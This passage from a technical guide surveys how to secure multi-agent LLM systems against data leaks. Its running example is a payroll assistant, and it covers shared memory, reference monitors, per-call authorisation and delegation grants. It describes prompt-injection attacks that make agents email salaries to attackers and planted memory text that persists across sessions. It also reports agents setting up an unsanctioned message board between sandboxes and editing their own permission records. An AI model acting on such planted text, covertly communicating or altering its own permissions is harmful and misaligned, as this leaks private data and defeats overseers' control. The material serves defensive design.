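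The software that connects the agents also mattered. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared two toolkits, LangGraph and AutoGen, using the same model in the hierarchy. When the value had to pass through at least one intermediate agent, an added agent received it in 60.3% of LangGraph runs and 2.8% of AutoGen runs. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. In AutoGen, each agent has to repeat the value in a new message, and it often gets lost. A designer deciding which agents to link should therefore check what the toolkit shares, since an agent with no direct link may still receive the whole conversation.

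The study also contains the best objection to effective reach. It tested a rule that withheld a value from a permitted recipient if any path led from that recipient to someone without permission. The rule blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures, because most of the possible paths were never used. The sample is small, but the result makes sense. Effective reach shows what could happen, so it is too blunt for deciding whether to allow each message. It works better for deciding in advance which agents get tools and links, because an attacker who can steer the agents may well use a path that ordinary work never does.

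### Cutting and typing the links

Limiting each agent's tools does little to stop attacks that travel in messages between agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents, using 14 kinds of attack with 50 variants each. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all old models by now, and reported the highest success rate among the three. When software outside the models restricted each agent to the tools of its role, agents could not directly use other tools, but attacks sent in messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time, the same as without the restriction.

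The simplest fix is to remove a link between agents, as AppOmni's separate teams do. In an orchestrator system this usually isn't enough, because the records agent and the mail agent both talk to the orchestrator rather than to each other. The designer has to cut or narrow the orchestrator's own links.

A narrowed, or typed, link accepts only fixed-format values, like those in the split designs. If the orchestrator can pass only a team code to the mail agent's software, and an ordinary program looks up the rest, the records agent can at most cause a manager to receive their own team's total. It can't send salaries anywhere an attacker could observe them, even through other agents.

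Paul and Nandy's evidence on checking messages is mixed. Their filter at every agent's boundary checked messages against a fixed structure, looked for instructions and limited length. Attacks through tool results fell from 43% to 9.5%, but attacks in messages between agents stayed at 31%. One possible reason is that the permitted structure, unlike a team code, still had room for free text.

Signing every message and recording its origin worked much better in the same test, cutting attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the payroll leak, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, and the records agent really did send the list of salaries. The record of origins would help only if the receiving software refused messages derived from text an outsider could edit.

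### Restricting who can call the sender

The company can also limit which agents may ask the mail agent to send anything. In ServiceNow, this means removing the record-management agent from the shared team or marking it as not discoverable, so that an agent reading strangers' tickets can't recruit it.

A rule that checks only the immediate caller is weak, though. In OMNI-LEAK, the notification agent took its instructions from the orchestrator, the caller that such a rule would approve. The mail agent's software should instead check which task the request belongs to. If only the monthly payroll job can trigger an email, and only once per team, then a question about someone's department can't trigger one. The same restriction has to apply when one agent delegates part of the task to another, which requires permissions that can shrink with each delegation but never grow.

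### Checking recipients at the sender

All outgoing email passes through the software that sends it, so a check there works no matter which agent an attacker has tricked. In OMNI-LEAK, the attackers' addresses were all at a public email provider, so a rule that allowed mail only to company addresses would have stopped every email leak.

That rule wouldn't protect the payroll office, where the attacker may be a colleague with a company mailbox. The mail software still needs the office's own address list and the fixed template from the earlier redesign.

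Checking recipients is much harder when the software first has to recognise private data in free text. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that compares each detected value with the rights of the agent about to receive it. Without a filter, 96.7% of the values that should have been withheld got through. Their filter cut this to 29.25%, about the same as deleting every detected value regardless of recipient (28.3%). It also kept 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, against 20.5% for deleting every detected value, although that difference comes from only 10 of the 405 scenarios in this test. The detector had missed 95.5% of the values that still got through. The payroll office can avoid this problem by keeping the total in its own field, where an ordinary program can identify it.

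Every channel that can carry data out needs its own recipient check. If an agent can also write to a table that the attacker can read, as in the smaller OMNI-LEAK systems, the data can leak through that table without reaching the mail software.

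## How shared memory, files and databases reconnect separated agents

Two agents that never message each other are still connected if one can write something the other reads. The connection could be a notes file, a log, memory kept between sessions or a database table like the public one in OMNI-LEAK. Anything like this that more than one agent can read or write is shared state.

According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early multi-agent systems gave each agent its own memory and relied on messages, so agents repeated work and often lacked context. To fix this, developers of later systems gave all the agents a common store, such as a shared document or a searchable database, often without checking which agent may read what. Files are especially exposed because, as Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a file, unlike a database, usually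 has no access rules of its own, so an agent that can open it can read all of it.

### Two leaks through one notes file

Suppose the company cuts every direct link between the records agent and the mail agent. An ordinary program gives the mail agent each team's total, and the mail agent sends the monthly emails and handles other correspondence. Both agents keep notes in one shared file so staff don't have to explain things twice. The records agent notes how to treat unusual payroll cases, and the mail agent notes which managers are on leave.

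```
directory notes --+
                  +--> records agent --> shared notes --> mail agent --> any mailbox
payroll table ----+
```

The records agent's effective reach still includes any mailbox, because its text can enter the mail agent's context through the file.

Private data can leak through shared notes without an attacker. In March, the records agent writes in the notes that Team 7's total rose because one employee got a raise, and includes the new salary. In April, someone asks the mail agent to write to a supplier about Team 7. The mail agent looks up the team in the notes, so it has the salary in its context and a tool that can email anyone. Only the model's judgement keeps the salary out of the email. Anyone who can open the notes can also read the salary there.

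Planted text can also stay in the file until another agent acts on it. In March, the attacker edits a directory note, and the records agent saves the text in the shared notes as a standing rule about who receives payroll summaries. The attacker then restores the directory entry. In April, the mail agent reads the rule and sends the team totals to the attacker, although it has never opened the directory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent finishes a routine expense summary but sends it to a different company because of text stored in an earlier session.

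| | Private data in the notes | Planted text in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | An agent that stores more than it needs to | Anyone whose text a writing agent reads |
| When the harm happens | When someone without a right to the data reads it | When an agent with useful permissions acts on it |
| What to restrict | Who may read the entry | Who may write it, and what it may influence |

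An attacker can combine the two by getting the records agent to copy the whole salary list into the notes and the mail agent to send it. If the mail software accepts only addresses on the payroll office's list, the email fails. But the salaries and the false rule remain in the notes, where they can reach any agent that can send data out another way, including agents the company adds later.

### How much private data agents store

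Agents often share private data that their task doesn't require. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested this with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario contains 29 private fields, of which the task needs only three. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, with a single agent and with a coordinator and one worker. Excluding incomplete runs left 4,979 traces, each covering both setups.

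They counted a leak whenever a private field that the task didn't need appeared in a channel, whether or not an outsider could see it. The benchmark covers seven channels:

| Channel | Example in the payroll assistant | Traces with a leak, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer to the payroll officer | 27.2% (43.2% with a single agent) |
| Messages between agents | A request from the orchestrator | 68.8% |
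| Shared memory | The notes file | 46.7% |
| Tool inputs | The text of a web lookup | 62–86%, depending on the model, in a sample of 100 scenarios |
| Logs | The contractor's activity log | Higher than for tool inputs, in the same sample |
| Tool outputs | Rows from the payroll table | Not measured at scale |
| Files and stored records | A saved report | Not measured at scale |

The 46.7% figure means that in almost half the traces, the agents stored at least one private fact they didn't need to store, not that an outsider stole anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between breaking a rule on how much to share, increasing the risk of a breach, and an actual breach, in which someone unauthorised receives the data. They measure broken rules and the conditions that increase the risk. A salary in the payroll notes breaks the rule immediately, but becomes a breach only when someone like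 the contractor reads it. The researchers accept that a company may tolerate some over-sharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs. The payroll office can't trust its agents that far, because they read text that outsiders can edit.

Attacks made little difference to these rates. Private data reached shared memory in 46.4% of traces without an attack and 45.9% of traces with the strongest attacks. In 41.7% of all traces, the final answer was clean but a message or memory entry contained a leak, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed the leak. In the corporate scenarios, which are closest to payroll work, this happened in 24.6% of traces.

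The rates depend heavily on the scenarios. In a smaller set of attack-free scenarios chosen to test defences, final outputs leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%), which reverses the main result. The five models are also old by now, and newer ones may share less. Every trace with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final answer, so counting memory leaks did not raise the total. This may not hold for agents connected only by a file.

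Filtering final answers doesn't protect the other channels: one output filter removed 98% of the leaks in final answers but had no effect on messages or memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter for the internal channels, which masks any private field that a channel isn't allowed to carry and blocks raw private records. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because of tasks where agents had a legitimate need to share data. When the researchers stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, only 35–65% of tasks succeeded.

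The filter had an advantage because the benchmark already lists which fields are private and which ones each task needs. At a company, someone would have to write that list for the payroll job.

### How long planted text keeps working

Planted text can remain effective long after the agent first reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long series of ordinary tasks and added planted text to one tool result near the start. Each later task began with a fresh context, so the text could influence it only through memory. The study compared five memory systems, which store information from past sessions and retrieve whatever seems relevant to a new one. The table shows results for 93 series in which all the tasks were of one type, such as banking, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

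| Memory system | Series in which the text entered memory | Later tasks for which memory returned it | Series with at least one later success | The same, after an automated search for more effective text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
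| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

The systems differ more in what they return than in what they store. Graphiti almost always stored the planted text but returned it only a third of the time, probably because it retrieves short extracted facts instead of full records of past sessions. Retrieving short facts makes attacks less frequent, but designers can't rely on it to prevent them.

Deleting the original entry may not remove the problem. Depending on the system, 18–40% of memory retrievals that returned planted text included copies or rewritten versions from later sessions. An agent that acts on a false rule may also record that it did so, which makes the rule look like established practice.

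Old entries don't reliably lose their effect. In mixed series of up to 60 tasks, attacks became less frequent over time with four of the systems, but with Letta they still succeeded in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, attacks never succeeded with Letta but succeeded at least once in 45.2% of series with Memora. A large memory may therefore hide planted text in one product but not in another.

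MemoryDojo tests one agent's memory over time, not memory shared by several agents. In its mixed series, which come closest to the payroll case, text planted for one type of work also took effect during another in four of the five systems, though less often. If agents share a memory, the later task may belong to an agent with more permissions than the one that read the planted text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, concludes that safety checks on individual agents are not enough when the shared store can itself carry compromised entries.

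Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user. Defences that relied on instructions to the model gave inconsistent protection.

### The rule against writing down

The US military had a similar problem in the 1970s, when people with different clearances used the same computers. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model with two main rules, which *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, summarises as "no read up, no write down". Users may not read anything above their clearance, and someone working at a secret level may not write to a less secret place, even one they have permission to open.

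For an agent, the simplest version tracks what it has read. Let $L(x)$ be the secrecy level of a place $x$, and $H(a)$ the highest level that agent $a$ has read from in the current session. The agent may write to $x$ only if

$$L(x) \geq H(a)$$

Suppose the company uses three levels: outside, staff and payroll. Once the records agent opens the payroll table, $H$ stays at the payroll level for the rest of the session.

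| Where the records agent tries to write | Level | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll office's private file | Payroll | Yes |
| The shared notes | Staff | No |
| The staff directory | Staff | No |
| The contractor's log | Outside | No |

This prevents the March leak, since the records agent can't put a salary in the shared notes whatever the reason. It also blocks a harmless note that the payroll table has a new column, because software can't easily tell whether text from a model that has seen salaries reveals one. In AgentLeak, 82% of the detected leaks were paraphrases, so searching for exact copies of known values would have missed most of them.

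Applied literally, the rule also forbids the monthly email, because a team's total comes from payroll data and a manager's mailbox is below the payroll level. The company needs declassification, a deliberate and checked decision to let labelled data go to a less restricted destination. The program that fills in the fixed email template already does this. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies a similar rule to present-day agents, blocking them from writing data derived from private records to an unauthorised destination unless a separate check declares the content safe. If that check wrongly approves content, private data leaks, so exceptions should be few and simple.

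Even with exceptions, the rule can cause label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block harmless actions too. For example, if the mail agent reads staff-level notes, it can no longer write to a supplier in that session.

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrecy, but they don't stop planted text from spreading. They let the records agent read a directory note, which is less secret than payroll, and save what it read in the payroll office's file. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model prevents this by reversing the rules, so that less trustworthy data can't flow into more trustworthy places. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, applies the idea to stored entries. An entry made from several others gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it.

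A designer can combine both ideas by giving each entry two labels. If an agent writes entry $m$ after reading a set of inputs $I$, then

$$\mathrm{secrecy}(m) = \max_{i \in I} \mathrm{secrecy}(i), \qquad \mathrm{trust}(m) = \min_{i \in I} \mathrm{trust}(i)$$

A summary of the payroll table and the directory notes is as secret as the table and as untrustworthy as the notes. The payroll officer may read it, but its contents must not determine who receives an email.

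### Dividing up the payroll assistant's notes

The simplest change is to give each agent its own notes file. Only the payroll office and the records agent can then read the payroll notes, and the mail agent keeps its correspondence notes elsewhere. In *AgentKernel* (2026), every agent memory entry is private until someone explicitly shares it, and the system never shares highly sensitive entries automatically.

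The division has to include caches, temporary folders and other places that people don't usually think of as memory. Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned message board that one of them had set up in an internal cache. Giving each user a separate memory isn't enough either. Gao, Chen and colleagues found in *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) that agents can include stored memories in the arguments they send to outside tools.

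Separate files also have a cost, because an agent can't recall things it would be entitled to know. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, keeps one store but labels each entry with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. A summary of several entries may go only to people who were entitled to all of them:

$$\mathrm{Aud}(m) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \mathrm{Aud}(s)$$

A summary should be visible only to people who are allowed to see every entry it draws on. If one note is open only to the manager of Team 7 and the payroll office, and another only to the manager of Team 8 and the payroll office, then only the payroll office can see a summary of both. The system can instead write a separate summary for each team. Before each model call, ordinary software removes any entry that someone in the current conversation isn't allowed to see. If it can't identify everyone present,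 it allows only public entries.

Liu tested this on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. No forbidden entry reached the model in any of 200,000 contexts, whereas a system that retrieved entries by relevance alone exposed forbidden ones in 82% of its contexts. With the labels, the share of relevant entries among the first five results was also 30 percentage points higher than with relevance alone, partly because forbidden entries no longer took up places. The guarantee holds only if the system identifies people correctly and checks every route into the model's context. It covers only who may read an entry, so it doesn't address planted text.

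For payroll, separate stores are easier to review than labels, and any remaining data flow between them can be one-way. An ordinary program copies each total from the payroll store to a table that the mail software reads, and the mail software can't write to the payroll store. The records agent can't read the mail agent's free-text notes, because outsiders can influence them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports such rules more generally by labelling agents, tools and databases and specifying which paths between them are valid.

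Every entry that remains shared should have a record of where it came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026) stores each entry's owner, permitted readers, source, trust label and any earlier entries it derives from. This lets the payroll office trace a false rule to the directory note and then delete every entry made from it. The deletion also has to cover backups, because restoring an old copy would otherwise bring the rule back. ClawMMU is designed to handle this case.

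Entries should also expire. The monthly totals can be deleted once the emails have been sent, and the records agent's case notes can be deleted at the end of each session unless the payroll office approves them. An expiry date limits how long planted text can influence agents, but it can't retrieve data that someone has already read.

A shared memory service may fail to replace an old entry with a corrected one. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, their own live memory service, with pairs of contradictory facts. When the service accepted both facts, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases. But a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of 400 writes before the service could compare the facts, partly because statements that differ by one word look almost identical to the filter. A correction to a recipient's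 address could fail for the same reason, so someone should check that the old entry is gone.

Finally, the company can set permissions for each field instead of for the whole file. The notes then become a table in which most entries have a fixed format:

| Field | Who may write it | Who may read it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team total | The program that adds up salaries | The mail software | After the email goes out |
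| Reason for a change | The records agent, from a fixed list | The mail software | After the email goes out |
| Delivery status | The mail software | The payroll office, the contractor | After three months |
| Payroll case notes | The records agent | The payroll office, the records agent | At the end of the session, unless approved |

These permissions have to apply to every way of reading an entry. When an agent requested an entry by its identifier, MemClaw checked which company the agent belonged to, but not whether it was allowed to see the entry. An agent restricted to its own group could fetch another group's data. Margalit and colleagues reported the flaw, which was fixed the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 forbidden requests failed.

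## Enforcing the restriction outside the model

Address lists, one-way links and field permissions protect the payroll data only if something enforces them every time an agent acts. Writing them into the agents' instructions, for example by telling the mail agent to send each total only to that team's manager, would be easiest but unreliable. The model would receive the rule in the same context as any text an attacker had planted, and it could follow either.

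### Why an instruction is not a restriction

In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, privacy instructions reduced average leakage across three models from 37.7% to 12.5–15.4%. The agents also completed more of their tasks. The payroll office should write such instructions, but a leak rate of even one in eight is far too high for salaries.

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) report a worse trade-off in *TRAP*. They gave 22 models documents containing private fields, such as a bank account number, and tested whether each model would use a field in a tool call when a task required it and whether it would reveal the field when asked directly. Every model that got more than 60% of the tool calls right revealed the field more than 73% of the time. Privacy instructions reduced the leaks but also made the models worse at the task, perhaps because a model told to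 withhold a value sometimes withholds it from the tool too. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, and the test covers only leaks in the models' replies.

Moon and colleagues also argue that no instruction can reduce the risk to zero. A language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero, so instructions and training can make a leak unlikely but not impossible. If an attack offers $N$ opportunities for a leak, and the chance at each is at least $\epsilon$, then

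$$P(\text{leak}) \geq 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^N$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 100 opportunities and 95% after 3,000. The weak step is the assumption that $\epsilon$ never falls below a fixed floor. If $\epsilon$ were one in a trillion, the formula would have no practical importance. The argument shows that an instruction can't guarantee secrecy, but not that a leak is likely.

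A model also can't check who wrote the text it reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected the private field 26.4 percentage points less often when a line in the request described the user as authorised than when it described the user as unauthorised. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, makes the same point about agents' saved memories, where a claim of authority is just more text. In Leong's tests, protections written into the prompt worked for only some models, and an adaptive attacker got past them on the vulnerable ones.

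David C therefore recommends safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do. AWS likewise tells cloud customers in *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* that authorisation written only into a prompt is not enough.

### What a reference monitor does

A reference monitor is ordinary software outside the model that checks every action before it runs. The model can only write a request. The monitor compares the request with a policy that people set in advance, and passes it to the tool or refuses it. An attacker who controls every word the model writes still can't change the policy.

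Security engineers traditionally require three properties of such a monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) explains how ARM, a monitor for agents that use MCP, meets them:

- *Complete mediation* means that no route to a tool bypasses the monitor. ARM is the only connection between the agent and the tool server.
- *Tamper-proofness* means that the agent can't alter the monitor or its rules. ARM runs in a separate process from the model.
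- *Verifiability* means that people can analyse and test the monitor. ARM applies a fixed sequence of rules, and any one of them can stop a call.

In the payroll assistant, complete mediation fails if the program runner can open its own network connections, so the company still needs its outbound limits. Enforcement is not tamper-proof if an agent can edit the record that defines its permissions, as some agents did in the multi-tenant experiment.

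Leong tested a monitor in 1,350 sandbox trials, using agents that could delete files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model read them. Agents also tried 83 times to delete files outside their permitted scope, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 34 of them, a link made an outside file appear to be inside the permitted folder, which a check of the written path alone would have missed.

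These checks give the same answer every time, so the result shows that the code worked as designed, not that it would withstand a determined attacker. Leong has also corrected the paper's first version and released no code, which makes the test hard to repeat. The trials still show a limit that matters for payroll. In 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid permission caused deletions that the monitor allowed because the permission covered them.

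### Which tools an agent sees and which calls it may make

A designer can control an agent's tools in two ways. *Tool exposure* determines which tools appear on the model's list. *Per-call authorisation* determines whether a call with particular values may run. Tool exposure can keep the mail tool off the records agent's list. The mail agent needs that tool on its list, so only per-call authorisation can distinguish an email to the manager of Team 7 from one to the contractor.

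The tools exposed to an agent can change during a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes hiding a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded a particular fact, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient. With this method, an agent asked only to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one.

The first test used 80 tasks and a simulated set of 100 tools, with a scripted agent that always obeyed planted text. When the agent could see every tool, all the attacks succeeded. When the software hid risky tools until the required authorisation was in place, none succeeded. A second test used seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. Showing only the tools needed for the next step still let attacks cause a risky call in 25% of trials. That figure comes from the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80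 tasks contained a risky short cut. Requiring authorisation as well reduced it to zero, and the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool.

The defence broke down when planted text could record the fact that unlocks a tool. If the payroll assistant marked a recipient as confirmed after finding the address in the staff directory, anyone who could edit the directory could unlock the mail tool. Iyer and Suresh Babu also acknowledge that their method does not stop bad values from being passed to a tool once it is visible.

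Payment software has a similar gap. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes keys that carry only the permissions a customer assigns, and those permissions determine which Stripe tools an agent can use. But a key that allows refunds doesn't limit the agent to legitimate ones.

### The June 2026 audit of agent toolkits

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether popular toolkits authorise individual calls. The June audit covered two general toolkits for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. For each, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check that runs after the model has written a call, compares the call's values with a policy and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.

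| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | Whether the tool exists and, usually, whether the values have the right format | Whether the values are allowed |
| LlamaIndex | Whether the tool exists | Whether the values are allowed |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Whether the action is on a fixed list and within the key's permissions | Whether the amount, customer or redirect address is allowed |

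All three toolkits controlled which tools were exposed to the model, but none authorised individual calls by default. When a model requests a tool that isn't on LlamaIndex's list, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model but doesn't raise a security alert.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system with LangChain tools. To simulate a manipulated model, the test used a fixed output containing a request to change the account that receives the merchant's money. LangChain's standard code made the change. With a per-call check, the same request failed. A similar demonstration worked on LlamaIndex.

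The gap matters more with low-cost models. In a separate benchmark by the same author, planted text led 12 low-cost models to attempt a forbidden call 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted one in 98% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The test software blocked the calls, so these figures count only attempts.

Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain's *Custom middleware* documents a hook that runs the developer's code around every tool call and can block the call. But developers have to know that the check is missing, write it, and keep it where the agent can't change it. For instance, if the payroll program runner could edit the application's files, it could remove a check stored there.

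The audit covers only particular versions of the public code, so it can't show what later releases do or account for any checks on Stripe's own servers. Mellafe Zuvic, its sole author, presents the findings as design gaps that developers should know about, not as registered vulnerabilities.

Later work supports the main finding. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined newer versions in August and found no built-in confinement in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. MCP offered partial protection, because its authorisation rules tie each access token to one server but don't narrow an agent's permissions when it delegates. They ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, although they note that none of the three toolkits claims to be an authorisation system. In November,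 *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still cited the June audit as evidence that default settings lag behind research.

### A check on each call

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, runs between the model and the tools. For each call it applies these rules in order:

1. If the policy doesn't list the tool, refuse.
2. If the policy lists permitted values for an argument and the call uses another value, refuse.
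3. If the call moves money, refuse unless the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If a repeated call could do harm, refuse unless trusted software has supplied a key that identifies the request, so that a duplicate can't take effect.
5. If every check passes, allow the call. If anything goes wrong during the checks, refuse.

For the payroll email, the policy would list the managers' addresses and the fixed template. No part of the policy may come from a model, even during set-up. So the company couldn't ask an agent to compile the address list from the staff directory, because a planted note could then change the policy as well as the request.

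As published, the algorithm checks only the arguments that the policy names. A policy that restricted the "to" field but omitted "bcc" would let the mail agent blind-copy anyone. The payroll office should therefore refuse any argument that the policy doesn't mention.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, including misspelled tool names, hidden characters and malformed amounts. One of these had succeeded earlier because it gave an amount that wasn't a number, which passed a simple comparison with the ceiling. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 was told the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds to find a way through. All 29 of its forbidden attempts failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls. This was a small evaluation by the tool's own author, and because the rules are fixed, 29 failures by one attacker are little evidence about holes it didn't try.

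Some permitted values aren't known in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) allows a sensitive value if it matches one fixed beforehand or if it appeared in the output of a named source tool during the session. If that tool hasn't run, the call fails. The method depends on a trustworthy source. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. For the payroll email, the source should therefore be the payroll office's own address list.

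### DelegateGuard's grants

A list of permitted values doesn't record who gave an agent its task, whether the task is still active or what the agent may pass on to another. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, published in October, add this with grants. A grant is an explicit record of what an agent may do for a task:

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

Two grants for the payroll assistant could look like this:

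| Part | Meaning | Records agent | Mail agent, for Team 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Holder | Records agent | Mail agent |
| $p$ | Purpose | Monthly payroll / totals | Monthly payroll / email |
| $L$ | Labels of data it may handle | Salaries, directory entries | Team 7's total |
| $O$ | Operations | Read, transform, transmit | Transmit |
| $S$ | Sinks | The payroll office's private store | The mailbox of Team 7's manager |
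| $d$ | How many more times the permission can be passed on | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ | Whether someone has revoked it | No | No |

Between the two agents, an ordinary program adds up the salaries and relabels each result as a team total, which is the declassification step.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor looks up the agent's grant and compares the actor $h_a$, purpose $p_a$, operation $o_a$, labels $L_a$ and sink $s_a$ with it. The action may run only if

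$$h_a = h, \quad p_a \preceq p, \quad o_a \in O, \quad L_a \subseteq L, \quad s_a \in S$$

and nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it came from. The symbol $\preceq$ means that one purpose is the same as another or falls under it, as "monthly payroll / email" falls under "monthly payroll". One failed condition is enough for a refusal. Agents refer to their grants through identifiers that they can't forge.

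An agent that delegates part of its task can create a new grant $G'$ from its own, but only if

$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d$$

Permissions can shrink at each step but never grow. In the paper's main example, an orchestrator summarising a confidential contract may show the result to the user or keep it inside the company. It can give a formatting agent permission only to reply to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address, the monitor blocks the grant before the formatting agent does anything.

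Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it. If the payroll officer spots a wrong total and cancels the job, a mail agent that starts its queued work an hour later can't send anything.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured the effect of this kind of narrowing in 2,000 simulated delegations. A compromised subordinate agent with its parent's full credential could perform all 8,100 possible actions. With narrowed permissions, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. The reduction follows from the rule itself, but it shows how much authority agents have when they share a password.

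### The payroll leak under DelegateGuard

Suppose the records agent follows the attacker's note in the directory and tries to put the list of salaries in its answer to the orchestrator. DelegateGuard treats a message to another agent as data sent to a sink. The orchestrator isn't one of the records agent's allowed sinks, so the monitor blocks the message.

If the list reached the mail agent some other way, an email to the contractor would fail because the contractor isn't a permitted recipient. But if the attacker were the manager of Team 7, who is a permitted recipient, only the label check would stop the email.

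It is safer for the payroll office's own software to issue the two small grants directly than to give the orchestrator one large grant and let it delegate. To pass on both permissions, the orchestrator would need salaries and totals among its labels, and the private store and the managers' mailboxes among its sinks. Because the test checks labels and sinks separately, this grant would also let the orchestrator email salaries to managers. Issuing a separate mail grant for each team also prevents Team 7's total from going to the manager of Team 8.

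Grants in DelegateGuard's prototype don't expire, and an agent can use them any number of times. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design from November, limits both how long a grant lasts and how often it can be used, and a delegated copy can't exceed the original's limits. With a limit of one use, the mail agent could send each manager a single email.

### What a monitor blind to content can't stop

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and never looks at a message's content or length. If a sink is both permitted and observable, an agent can send any secret through it with the monitor's approval (Proposition 1).

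If the monitor allows a harmless message to that sink, it must also allow an otherwise identical message whose text is the secret, because it bases both decisions on the same facts. Anyone who can read the sink can then read the secret.

A manager's mailbox is an observable sink for salaries, because the manager isn't entitled to see them. If the mail agent can write free text, the email it is allowed to send to the manager of Team 7 could contain the whole payroll table.

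The proof assumes that the secret travels under the same labels as the harmless message. This can happen because the permitted label is too broad, or because an agent mislabels what it sends. Tran-Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether agents can mislabel data. In their design, the software that fetches data attaches the labels, and agents can't remove them. In their hardest tests, however, the monitor relies on labels that the agent declares, so an agent could drop a label and post a secret publicly. A working system would have to track labels outside the model, as CaMeL does. Reliable labels help, but they can't show whether a sentence written by a model that has read both salaries and totals reveals only the total.

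Closing the gap requires some control over the content. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that searches every value in a tool call for protected data, including the results of known calculations, but can't recognise arbitrary paraphrases. The payroll email's fixed template makes such a search unnecessary. Limiting a message's length also helps, and the proposition doesn't cover monitors that do so.

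### DelegateGuard compared with simpler defences

Tran-Truong and colleagues used scripted agents to run whole workflows under five treatments. They invented five office jobs, such as sorting email, summarising a contract and reviewing code, each with one legitimate destination for the result. They planted attacks in tool results, shared memory and messages between agents, and arranged the agents in three ways. This gave 45 attacked runs per treatment, each paired with a normal run.

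| Treatment | Attacked runs that leaked | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 20% | 100% |
| Checks on labels alone | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any output containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted sinks each cut the leak rate from 0.73 to 0.20 without blocking any legitimate work. A small company could use a list to get the same protection against the basic attack, in which an agent sends data somewhere its task doesn't require.

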